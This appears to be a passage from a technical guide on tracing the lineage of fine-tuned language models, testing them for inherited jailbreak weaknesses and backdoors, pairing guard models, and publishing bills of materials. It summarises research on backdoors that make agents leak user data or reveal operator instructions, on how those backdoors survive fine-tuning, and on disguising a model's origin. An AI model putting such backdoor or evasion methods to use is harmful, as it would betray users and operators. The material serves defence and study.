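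One measure of closeness is the cosine. If a and b are the two models' weights written out as long lists,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Another measure is the ordinary distance between the weights, averaged over the layers. Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between this distance and the number of steps separating two models in a tree of 21 image models.

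Their tests also included three models fine-tuned from one parent in the same way, but with different random seeds. Each was closer to the parent than to its siblings. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite in the hub's metadata, where siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Similar cards and tags may therefore show that two models share a parent, but they are a poor guide to which one came from the other.

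### modelDNA, step by step

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA turns this kind of comparison into a tool that runs on an ordinary computer:

```
pip install modeldna
modeldna scan fdtn-ai/Foundation-Sec-8B
```

The scan works as follows:

1. The tool reads the index at the start of each safetensors file, then requests only selected parts of the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, which takes about two minutes.
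2. It gives each weight matrix a standard name, because model makers use different ones. A fixed formula based on that name and the layer number then selects 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. Any two models with matching shapes therefore supply numbers from the same positions.
3. It builds a fingerprint from four kinds of evidence: how widely the weights vary in each layer, the small lists of scaling factors and biases, the sampled weights themselves, and the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs.
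4. It compares the fingerprint with those of 37 base models. If the numbers of layers differ, it leaves out the layer-by-layer comparison.
5. It combines the four results into a probability of descent. If it cannot compute one result, it uses the average for unrelated models, so a gap does not count as evidence of a match.
6. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or more, and "suggestive, not conclusive" between 0.50 and 0.90. The report shows each score beside the background distribution, the range of scores that unrelated models get.

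The range of scores among unrelated models matters because such models can look fairly similar on some measures. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer variation in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, while known descendants scored above 0.9. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's.

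### Benchmark results and errors

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins outside the metadata field. They scored 13, excluding two with known problems. The tool identified the right parent for all 13, with probabilities of at least 0.9426, and gave no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The highest-scoring unrelated pair had a probability of 0.6596, which the tool would have labelled suggestive, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty.

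At the 95% confidence level, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 79%, and the results for unrelated pairs are compatible with a false match rate as high as about 2.8%. Even a 1% rate would matter in a scan against 37 bases, because about 31% of scans would produce at least one false match if the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower because incompatible shapes rule out many comparisons, but a surprising match is still worth confirming by other means. The tool's developers fitted its probabilities on artificial examples, and they trust its rankings more than the exact values.

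The errors and missing answers were mostly about the kind of descent:

- Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but the tool called it a quantised copy because its weights had moved so little.
- AlphaMonarch-7B has several merged ancestors, all descended from Mistral. The tool placed it in the right family but did not recognise a merge.
- SOLAR-10.7B's makers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match.
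- A copy quantised with the GPTQ method got no verdict, although its true parent ranked first on the evidence the tool could read.

The last two are the models left out of the main score. The GPTQ result matters for security models because the tool cannot unpack the similar AWQ format either. It could not read the main weights in the AWQ version of CyberSecQwen-4B, but it can read GGUF, the format of the other four-bit version.

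The 13 also included CodeLlama-7B and a Qwen coding model, whose makers continued pretraining on far more text than the 5.1 billion tokens Cisco used for Foundation-Sec-8B. The lowest probability for such a model was 0.9796. The tool should therefore recognise Foundation-Sec-8B, which was not in the benchmark, as a descendant of Llama.

### One verdict in numbers

Bin Adil and Aamir also give figures for a four-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1. The tool read 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file, converted the sampled weights back to ordinary numbers and compared them with two full-precision models:

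| Compared with | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, the parent | 0.998 |
| An unrelated model of the same shape | 0.003 |

Two unrelated lists of N numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√N. For 524,288 sampled numbers, that is about 0.0014, so a cosine of 0.003 is very near what chance would produce. The cosine of 0.998 is hundreds of times higher and leaves no serious doubt about the parent model.

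The cosine also gives the size of the rounding error. If the error is unrelated to the weights and has relative size e, the cosine is 1/√(1 + e²). A cosine of 0.998 gives e ≈ 0.063, so quantisation changed the weights by about 6% of their overall size.

How a checkpoint was derived from its base model is less certain. Rounding weights to four bits can change them as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool labels a file with changes of that size a fine-tune and notes that it may equally be a quantised copy. When it finds a match, the tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the named parent.

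### Working out direction without the weights

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first. Release dates usually establish the order, unless one party claims to have had an earlier, unpublished version.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., November 2026) uses log-likelihoods, which measure the probability a model assigns to a given answer, to infer which of two related models is the parent. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's training answers, and later descendants tend to keep the increase. A true child should therefore show a clear gain over its parent on one task and little change on the others.

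For each possible parent and child, the method, called TRACE-Edge, calculates the average change on every task. The score is the largest gain, minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the biggest loss, whichever is greater. Suppose someone fine-tunes base model R on mathematics to make A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make B. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Proposed link | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Change in summarising | Score |
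|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the parent of B (true) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R is the parent of B | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B is the parent of A | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The first link wins, and the method then chooses the whole tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models to test the method. With the actual training examples, it found the right parent 74.0% of the time. With fresh examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 55.8%, against 50.7% for a simpler method based on output similarity. Assuming that every model came directly from the root would have been right 31.7% of the time.

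In the trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B, the base of Foundation-Sec-8B, accuracy with fresh examples was only 23.3%, worse than that assumption. The method also requires knowing the tasks and having every model in the tree. It normally requires knowing the root too, though the researchers offer a way to estimate it.

Its advantage is that it doesn't need the weights. A company that pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model may have access to that model only through an online service that returns log-likelihoods. For downloadable models, weights are better evidence. In the same trees, comparing weight distances found every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent.

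### Using a third model to find direction

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) uses a third model from the same family, the witness, to infer from the weights which of two models was derived from the other. Suppose a parent has two children, one of which serves as the witness. The weight changes from the parent to each child point in nearly unrelated directions, because the children were trained on different data. The changes from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions, because both involve undoing the first child's training.

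For each candidate, the test calculates the cosine between its weight differences to the other two models, then picks the candidate with the lower cosine as the parent. If the two children's updates are unrelated and equally large, the cosine is 0 from the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the child. In real language models, Li and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child.

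A test of the method covered 176 language models in 16 families. With one third model as a "witness", the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. It was worse at telling a parent-child pair from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. To test Foundation-Sec-8B against Llama-3.1-8B, a user could try any of Llama's other 1,754 listed fine-tunes as the witness.

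The method fails when the child's and witness's updates are too similar in direction, or when the child's update is much smaller than the witness's. If ρ is the cosine between the two updates and λ is the size of the child's update divided by the witness's, the method works when ρ < λ/2. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the child's update must be more than a fifth the size of the witness's. The method is therefore more likely to fail on very lightly fine-tuned models.

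The correct answers in this test came from the hub's own metadata and descriptions, so the 95.3% measures agreement with what publishers declared, and some declarations may be wrong. Most of the families also had only one generation of descendants. In a separate test, the researchers trained five chains of three successive fine-tunes themselves, and the method ordered the models correctly in all five.

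Such results can transfer poorly. An older method by Horwitz and colleagues used the number of unusually large or small weights to determine which of two related models came from the other. It correctly recovered 83% or more of the links in each of their main test collections of image models, but identified the root in only three of the 16 families of language models tested by Li and colleagues.

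### Where the tests fail

| Difficulty | modelDNA | Log-likelihoods | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Needs a list of possible parents | Does not cover merges | Usually places a merge below its family's root, but does not name its parents |
| Heavy retraining | Recognised the continued pretraining in its benchmark, but not designed for retraining meant to hide a model's origin | Tested only on ordinary fine-tuning | A witness that has moved much further than the child can reverse the answer |
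| Distillation | Cannot detect it | Does not cover it | Cannot detect it |
| Missing models | Reports no match if the base is not in its database | Assumes every model in the tree is available | Needs a third family member |
| Deliberate disguise | Some evidence survives simple tricks | No test against disguise | No validation against tampering |

Distillation trains a new model on the answers of another, called the teacher model. The two share no weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the connection, although some licences still count the new model as derived. Identifying the teacher model that generated CyberSecQwen-4B's training data would require the publisher's records or tests of the models' behaviour.

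OpenAI has not named the checkpoint its Privacy Filter started from, so there are no known reference weights to compare it with. Comparing the filter with every public model could find a public relative, but could not confirm descent from an unpublished checkpoint. Finding no match therefore does not show that a maker trained a model from scratch.

Merges are easier to trace if the user can guess the parent models. Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, a simple merge's sampled weights combine its parents' sampled weights in the same proportions as the full models. The tool finds the best-fitting proportions that add up to one. For Monarch-7B, whose author published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still rated the evidence for a merge as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. An incomplete list of candidates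 can also produce misleading results. When the list for AlphaMonarch-7B included its grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44.

Someone can disguise a model by reordering its internal units and adjusting the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different positions, so comparing them directly with the base model's fails. Reordering leaves the singular values of the weight matrices unchanged, so it is suspicious if two models match on those but not on the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that stronger published attacks can defeat fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

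### "Descends from Llama" and "safe because Llama is"

A match with a trusted base does not make a derived model trustworthy. The cosine between Nous-Hermes and Llama 2 was 0.9998, so by the earlier formula, fine-tuning changed the weights by about 2% of their overall size. That change turned a base model into a chat assistant, yet it was only about a third as large as the change that rounding made in the four-bit copy of Mistral. A harmful change could be just as small, so a lineage test could identify the parent correctly without detecting the harm.

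The argument also assumes that the base model is safe for the new purpose. Even a careful fine-tuner can pass on an undiscovered fault in the base or weaken one of its safeguards. A user who knows which base a model came from can see which known faults to test for and which licences to read, but the derived model still needs its own tests.

A mismatch between the stated base model and the weights is often more informative than a match. If a card names Llama as the base and the weights clearly match Qwen, the publisher is wrong about the licence terms and about which faults the model may have inherited. A user should ask for an explanation before relying on anything else in the card.

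## Testing for weaknesses inherited from the base model

Once a user knows which base model a security model was built from, they can test it for inherited weaknesses. The security model probably keeps most of the base model's abilities and faults, including faults that nobody has found yet. Ogawa and colleagues point out that a weakness can spread from a base model to the models derived from it, but not the reverse.

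### What a derived model keeps

A derived model inherits knowledge from its base model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) explains that Cisco's team did not try to teach the Instruct model new security facts and relied mainly on the base model's pretraining for them. Any gaps in that pretraining are therefore likely to carry over to the Instruct model.

A guard model's performance also depends on its base model. *TRACE* (2026) found that guards built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The base is only part of the explanation, because guard makers also use different training data. Size doesn't reliably predict performance either. *TRACE* found that larger guards did better than smaller ones in the same family, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety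 Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 beat the larger ones.

A guard can also keep abilities it no longer needs, such as writing free-form text. In the same tests, some attack prompts made two guard models, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, write disinformation articles and guides to social engineering instead of classifying the prompt. Protect AI's detector cannot fail in this way because it only outputs a label.

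### Inputs that work on both parent and child

Some wordings make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such wordings still work after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and programming. They then used each original model to search for these wordings and tried them on its fine-tuned versions.

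Attack inputs found on a model's own parent worked better than those found on an unrelated model. With the most effective search method, between 62.6% and 89.0% of 100 harmful requests succeeded, depending on the parent. Further training on human preferences lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and quantisation changed it by at most 6 points.

Inherited weaknesses matter most to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private. An attacker who learns which base model the company used can practise attacks on the public version without sending the company any suspicious messages. If the derived model is also public, the attacker can practise on it directly.

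Switching to a different base model gives only partial protection. Tan and colleagues often saw success rates above 60% even when the attack was developed on an unrelated base model. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found similar results in image models, where attacks developed on a mismatched base model were sometimes stronger than those developed on the matching one.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

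A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. If the base model has a backdoor, the fine-tuner may pass it on without knowing. Fine-tuning corrects the mistakes a model makes on the training examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct the hidden behaviour, although it may fade as the weights change.

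How far a backdoor fades with further fine-tuning varies greatly between experiments. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to leak user data when a trigger appeared. They tampered with half of the training examples in the tool-use experiment and a quarter in the web-browsing experiment, then fine-tuned the models on clean data only. In the web-browsing experiment, this was a clean version of the data they had tampered with, which should have given the training a good chance of overwriting the backdoor.

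In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its operator's confidential instructions, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, classifying news stories. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents of three sizes. At the start, all three showed the hidden behaviour in 100% of triggered cases. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary backdoors with one designed to survive continual fine-tuning.

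| Experiment | Clean training | Hidden behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | 1,000 to 5,000 examples | Over 90% of triggered cases |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Clean version of the original data | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | News classification | About 40% |
| Zhan and colleagues, three model sizes | 3,000 training steps on coding tasks | 8%, 20% and 7% |
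| Cui and colleagues, ordinary backdoors | Several rounds on different tasks | Lost 50% to 70% of their effect |
| Cui and colleagues, designed to last | Several rounds on different tasks | Kept over 99% of its effect |

The best explanation for these differences comes from Zhan and colleagues, who compared models that differed mainly in one respect. Backdoors survived better when they were initially stronger and when the clean training pushed the weights in directions that did not conflict with the hidden behaviour. The heavy tampering by Boisvert and colleagues fits the first factor. Even if two backdoors both work every time at first, one may be much more firmly established than the other. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in their middle-sized model before the clean training, the share of triggered cases that still produced the hidden behaviour afterwards rose from 20%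 to 74%.

This explanation is tentative, because the experiments also used different models, amounts of training and definitions of success. How closely the clean data matches the original data does not seem to explain the results on its own, since the closest match, in the web experiment, left the backdoor fully intact.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, also did little to remove the hidden behaviour. In a separate test by Boisvert and colleagues, it raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the rate of the hidden behaviour fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Rewarding task completion does not discourage the model from leaking data along the way. In the main test by Zhan and colleagues, the rates changed by at most one percentage point after this stage.

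A trigger with a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If it works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, the attacker has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

### Laboratory backdoors and known attacks

Researchers built all of these backdoors themselves, and none of the tampered models was a guard model. The documented attacks through Hugging Face have instead relied on malicious code in the files. One example is the fake language model with a 10.2 kB weights file, which contained no real weights according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. ReversingLabs also found malicious pickle files on the hub.

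There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker releasing a model with a trained-in trigger and using it against people who downloaded it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves none of the traces that can expose malicious code, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file.

### When a guard shares a base with the model it protects

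Operators often put a guard model in front of a language model so that each can catch what the other misses. This helps less if both fail on the same inputs, which is more likely when they share a base model. If someone had tampered with that base model, a single trigger might affect both.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and the guard model recommended for it probably share a base model. The Instruct model derives from Llama-3.1-8B, and its model card, published by fdtn-ai, recommends "LlamaGuard" without giving a version. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists three versions, built on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the later Reasoning model, Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) names Llama-Guard-3-8B, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B. If Cisco also used that version for the Instruct model, the guard and the model it protects come from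 the same weights.

Pairing the models with the guard still helped in Cisco's HarmBench tests. The Instruct model scored 91.98% alone and 99.25% with the guard. Those scores fit a set of 399 prompts with 32 failures alone and three with the guard, so the guard stopped 29 of the 32. The Reasoning model's score rose from 93.00% to 98.25%, which means the guard stopped 21 of 28 failures. The Instruct model scored 95.00% when it was retested for the second technical report, so small differences between such scores mean little.

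The combined score shows how many of these prompts got past both models, but not whether the two tend to fail together, because the card doesn't give the guard's own score on the same prompts. The guard missed three of the 32 prompts that the Instruct model failed on, or about 9%. That would suggest independent failures if the guard also misses about 9% of harmful prompts in general, but a strong tendency to fail together if it normally misses only 1%. Three prompts are also too few to be conclusive.

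HarmBench was an easy test here too. The Instruct model's technical report describes the prompts as a check for "simple toxicity" and says that Cisco did not train the model to resist adversarial techniques. A real attacker would look for the few inputs that defeat both models and keep using them.

### Independent and correlated misses

Suppose that an operator sends 10,000 harmful requests to a model and its guard. Tested separately, the model answers 800 of them (8%) and the guard misses 1,000 (10%). The number that get past both depends on how far the two groups overlap:

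| Relationship between the misses | Requests that get past both | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 99.2% |
| Half of the model's failures are also guard misses | 400 | 96.0% |
| All of the model's failures are also guard misses | 800 | 92.0% |

In the last row, the guard catches 90% of harmful requests on its own but adds nothing to the model's protection. The separate scores are the same in all three rows, so they cannot show which row applies.

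If p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the share of requests that get past both is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the three rows correspond to correlations of 0, about 0.39 and about 0.88. An operator can measure the overlap by running both models separately on the same requests and counting the requests that both miss. In a test of 400 requests, both models would be expected to miss about three if their misses were independent and 16 at the middle row's rate, so even a small test can reveal a strong overlap.

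Even unrelated models normally share some failures, because some requests are difficult for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

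In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could have affected these figures. These studies tested general language models, so they don't show how strongly a guard's misses overlap with those of the model it protects. They suggest that choosing a guard with a different base model is sensible but not enough. The better choice is the guard that shares the fewest misses with the protected model on the operator's own requests, even if another guard scores higher alone.

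### Looking for new behaviour in the weights

When both sets of weights are available, a user can subtract the base from the derived model and examine what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method that works like this:

1. For each weight matrix, calculate the difference ΔW = W_derived − W_base.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by size, to find the few directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix most.
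3. Run the derived model on ordinary inputs and record how strongly its internal activity lines up with those directions.
4. Flag later inputs for which the alignment falls outside the normal range.

The largest directions tend to correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to identify what the makers of several well-known chat models had focused on, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. They also report detecting newly added behaviour with high precision.

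The method did much worse when Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their tampered agents. It flagged every triggered case, but also 97% of harmless tasks in the tool-use experiment and 100% in the web experiment. The researchers blame the third step, where they set the normal range using data that differed from the test tasks, so harmless tasks looked abnormal. A company with a large sample of its own traffic might do better, provided the sample contains no triggers.

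A large change in the weights is not evidence of bad intent. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a tampered fine-tune with a harmless one made in a similar way, and the weight check flagged both. Each had changed 196 weight matrices, and their most extreme changes scored 14.64 and 14.08 on the same scale.

A more basic limitation of subtraction is that anything present in both models cancels out. The difference between Foundation-Sec-8B and Llama-3.1-8B shows what Cisco's training added, but not a backdoor that was already in Llama and survived unchanged. To find tampering in a base model, the user needs an earlier copy from a trusted source. For a re-uploaded base, this could be the original maker's version. For the original maker's own pretrained model, there may be no earlier version to compare.

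Some scanners look for signs of a backdoor in the model's behaviour instead. Microsoft announced research towards one in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to MalwareTips' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Because it is designed for models that generate text, it would probably not suit a small classifier such as Protect AI's detector.

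Microsoft says the scanner has a low false positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). Tanveer's scanner identified four of five tampered models, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger was not a word or phrase, and a third scanner missed it.

Guard models are a poor substitute for these tools. Boisvert and colleagues used several to screen training data for planted examples. In the web data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 7.5% of the planted examples and 9.3% of the clean ones, while Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged 1% or less of either. The planted actions looked like normal tool use, and the guards had no information showing that the destination belonged to an attacker.

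### An acceptance test

Before putting a derived model into use, a company can combine these checks:

1. Fix the exact versions of the derived model and its base, and run both on the same inputs with the same settings.
2. Use fresh examples from the planned deployment, including difficult harmless ones.
3. Add inputs that are already known to defeat the base.
4. If a guard will protect the model, test both separately and count the joint misses.
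5. If a trusted copy of the base is available, examine the weight differences and investigate any unexpected behaviour.
6. Repeat the test after quantising the model or changing its chat template, because users will get that version.

In the first step, the result for each input is more informative than the average:

| | Derived model right | Derived model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base right | Ability kept | Fault probably added by fine-tuning |
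| Base wrong | Fault corrected | Fault probably inherited |

Average scores can still give an early sign of what a model has lost. Cisco's Instruct model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at classifying vulnerabilities (69.2% against 55.8%), but scored lower on SecBench, another security test (68.5% against 72.3%), and on the general-knowledge test MMLU (60.2% against 67.9%). A team that planned to use Cisco's model only for vulnerabilities would gain from it, but it might not be an improvement as a general assistant.

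Meta's Instruct model and Cisco's model both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the differences between them come from Meta's training. Comparing Cisco's model directly with the base is difficult because the base doesn't follow instructions reliably. Many guard models are also hard to compare with their base, which doesn't output "safe" or "unsafe" labels. Testing another guard built on the same base can help show which faults the two share.

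Cisco's team checked several popular training datasets for overlap with security tests. In one, Primus-Reasoning, it found roughly three-quarters or more of the questions from the vulnerability test CTI-RCM, depending on how it measured the overlap. A model trained on that dataset could score well by remembering the answers, which is a good reason to use fresh data for testing.

A model that makes no mistakes on 400 representative inputs could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. The test provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor, because an ordinary sample is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

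The tampered models passed ordinary tests. After fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues' model classified news stories with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base. Zhan and colleagues tested agents on 100 cases without the trigger and never saw the hidden behaviour. Testing more examples of the same kind would not have exposed either backdoor.

The remaining protection is to keep the first isolated test's limits on passwords and network access in place, so that a triggered backdoor has less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. Those limits don't stop a backdoor from making a guard model label an attack "safe", so the system behind the guard should not take hard-to-undo actions based on that label alone.

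## Publishing a derived model and keeping it up to date

Most of the checks in the earlier sections are slow because a publisher left out information. A fine-tuner who documents the base model, the data and the changes at release can save every later user that work.

### What a release needs

Suppose a small team, Harbour Lab, fine-tunes an invented Apache-2.0 base model, `northfield/textbase-200m`, to detect prompt injections in email. It calls the result Mailguard. Besides the weights, configuration and tokenizer, the repository needs these files, in this order:

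| | File | What Harbour Lab puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `LICENSE` | The full Apache-2.0 text |
| 2 | `NOTICE` | The base maker's copyright and attribution lines, unchanged, followed by Harbour Lab's own |
| 3 | `CHANGES.md` | "Replaced the output layer and fine-tuned all weights. Tokenizer unchanged.", with the date |
| 4 | `README.md` | The header fields for licence, base model and datasets, and the base's exact commit identifier |
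| 5 | `DATASETS.md` | Each dataset's name, version, source, licence and number of examples used |
| 6 | `results.json` | Scores for Mailguard and the base on the same inputs, with the settings |
| 7 | `SECURITY.md` | An address for reporting faults and the time the team expects to take to reply |

The first three files cover the Apache-2.0 conditions. The safetensors format also allows short text notes at the start of the weights file, so Harbour Lab can put its notice of changes in the changed file itself.

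The `base_model` field in the model card's header takes a name but no version, so the base model's commit identifier has to go in the card's text. The team should record the identifier and the dataset versions before training starts, because both are hard to reconstruct months later.

The base model has no output for "injection", so it can't be scored on the sixth file as it is. Harbour Lab can freeze the base's weights, train only a new output layer on the same examples, and report the resulting score beside Mailguard's. The difference measures what the full fine-tuning added.

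The security contact matters more for a detector than for most models. Without a private address, someone who finds a wording that gets past Mailguard can only keep quiet or post it on a public discussion page.

Users also need to be able to find this information. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README, while 42.0% of users expected them in a configuration file. Links in the README to each of the other files solve most of this problem.

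### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. A shortened CycloneDX entry for Mailguard might look like this:

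```
{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "mailguard",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/harbour-lab/mailguard@4be1...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "textbase-200m",
     "purl": "pkg:huggingface/northfield/textbase-200m@71d0..."}]}}
```

The `purl` lines are standard identifiers that include the exact commit, and `pedigree` holds the lineage. CycloneDX also has fields for datasets, test results and limitations.

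SPDX handles licences more carefully. Its *AI* profile requires each model to have exactly one declared licence, named by the publisher, and exactly one concluded licence, determined by the writer of the bill of materials after looking into it. For Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, the declared licence would be Apache-2.0 and the concluded one would combine Apache-2.0 with Meta's Llama terms. Most of the descriptive fields are optional, including the limitations and energy-use fields listed in nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*.

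In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries proposed a common list of contents, with 50 voluntary elements in seven groups, including a model's hash, lineage and licence, the maker's security contact file, and links to known vulnerabilities (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

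Their own shorter list has two features that suit model hubs. It distinguishes between a model's supplier, from whom the user got it, and its origin, the organisation that trained it. For the re-uploaded copy of Foundation-Sec-8B described earlier, the supplier is hybridfree and the origin is Cisco. Companies are also meant to record missing information as a "known unknown", which shows the reader that somebody looked for it. If a bill just has a blank where the teacher model should be, there may have been no teacher, or nobody may have asked.

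### How complete generated bills are

Few publishers write a bill by hand, so in practice most come from tools that read a model's page on the hub. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads:

| Information | Share of bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
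| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A description beyond placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The generator also scores each bill out of 100. The average was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the bills are, because every bill gets 20 points for the basic structure of a CycloneDX file, which the generator writes itself. The model card section is worth 30 points, and the average bill got about six.

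The 0% for intended use is almost certainly a fault in the tool. Many publishers describe intended uses, so their absence from all of the nearly 98,000 bills suggests the generator cannot find this text or has nowhere to put it. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an evaluation of generated bills that traced 99.18% of missing data fields to information that was absent from the model card or in a section the tool did not read. Since the figure combines the two causes, it doesn't show how much publishers could fix by writing more.

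Licence information, by contrast, is more complete here than across the hub as a whole. About 27% of the bills have no licence, while Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 65.0% of Hugging Face models have no recognisable licence tag. Leaving out models with few downloads probably explains much of the difference.

A high score is also weak evidence that the publisher was careful. Many of the 269 bills that shared the top score were for GGUF conversions and other redistributed versions of well-known models. Someone who converts a model and copies its card can get full credit for describing training they know nothing about.

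Other evidence suggests that hub data can fill less than half of a full bill. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company in which web scraping and external services filled 40% of the fields for other makers' models. The rest has to come from whoever trained the model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that writes and signs the bill automatically while the model trains, when the data and settings are still at hand. The bill covers only that training step, so if Harbour Lab used the platform, the bill would record Mailguard's fine-tuning but not how the base maker trained `textbase-200m`.

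### Running and updating a model

An operator who puts Mailguard into service takes on a different set of jobs:

1. Keep an internal copy of the whole repository, including the licence and the model card. Save the loading software too, since a later version may not open old files. For an adapter, also save the base model.
2. Log the commit, the file hashes and the date for each deployment, and list the applications that use the model.
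3. Watch for changes to the model, its base and the loading software.
4. Before updating, run the acceptance test on the old and new versions together.
5. Keep the old version ready to restart, and practise switching back.

Hugging Face users can watch a repository for new discussions, but notices sent to one employee's inbox are easy to miss. A short daily script is more reliable:

```
from huggingface_hub import model_info

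NAME = "harbour-lab/mailguard"
IN_USE = "4be1..."      # full commit identifier

m = model_info(NAME)
if m.id != NAME:
    print("Moved to", m.id)
if m.sha != IN_USE:
    print("New version", m.sha)
```

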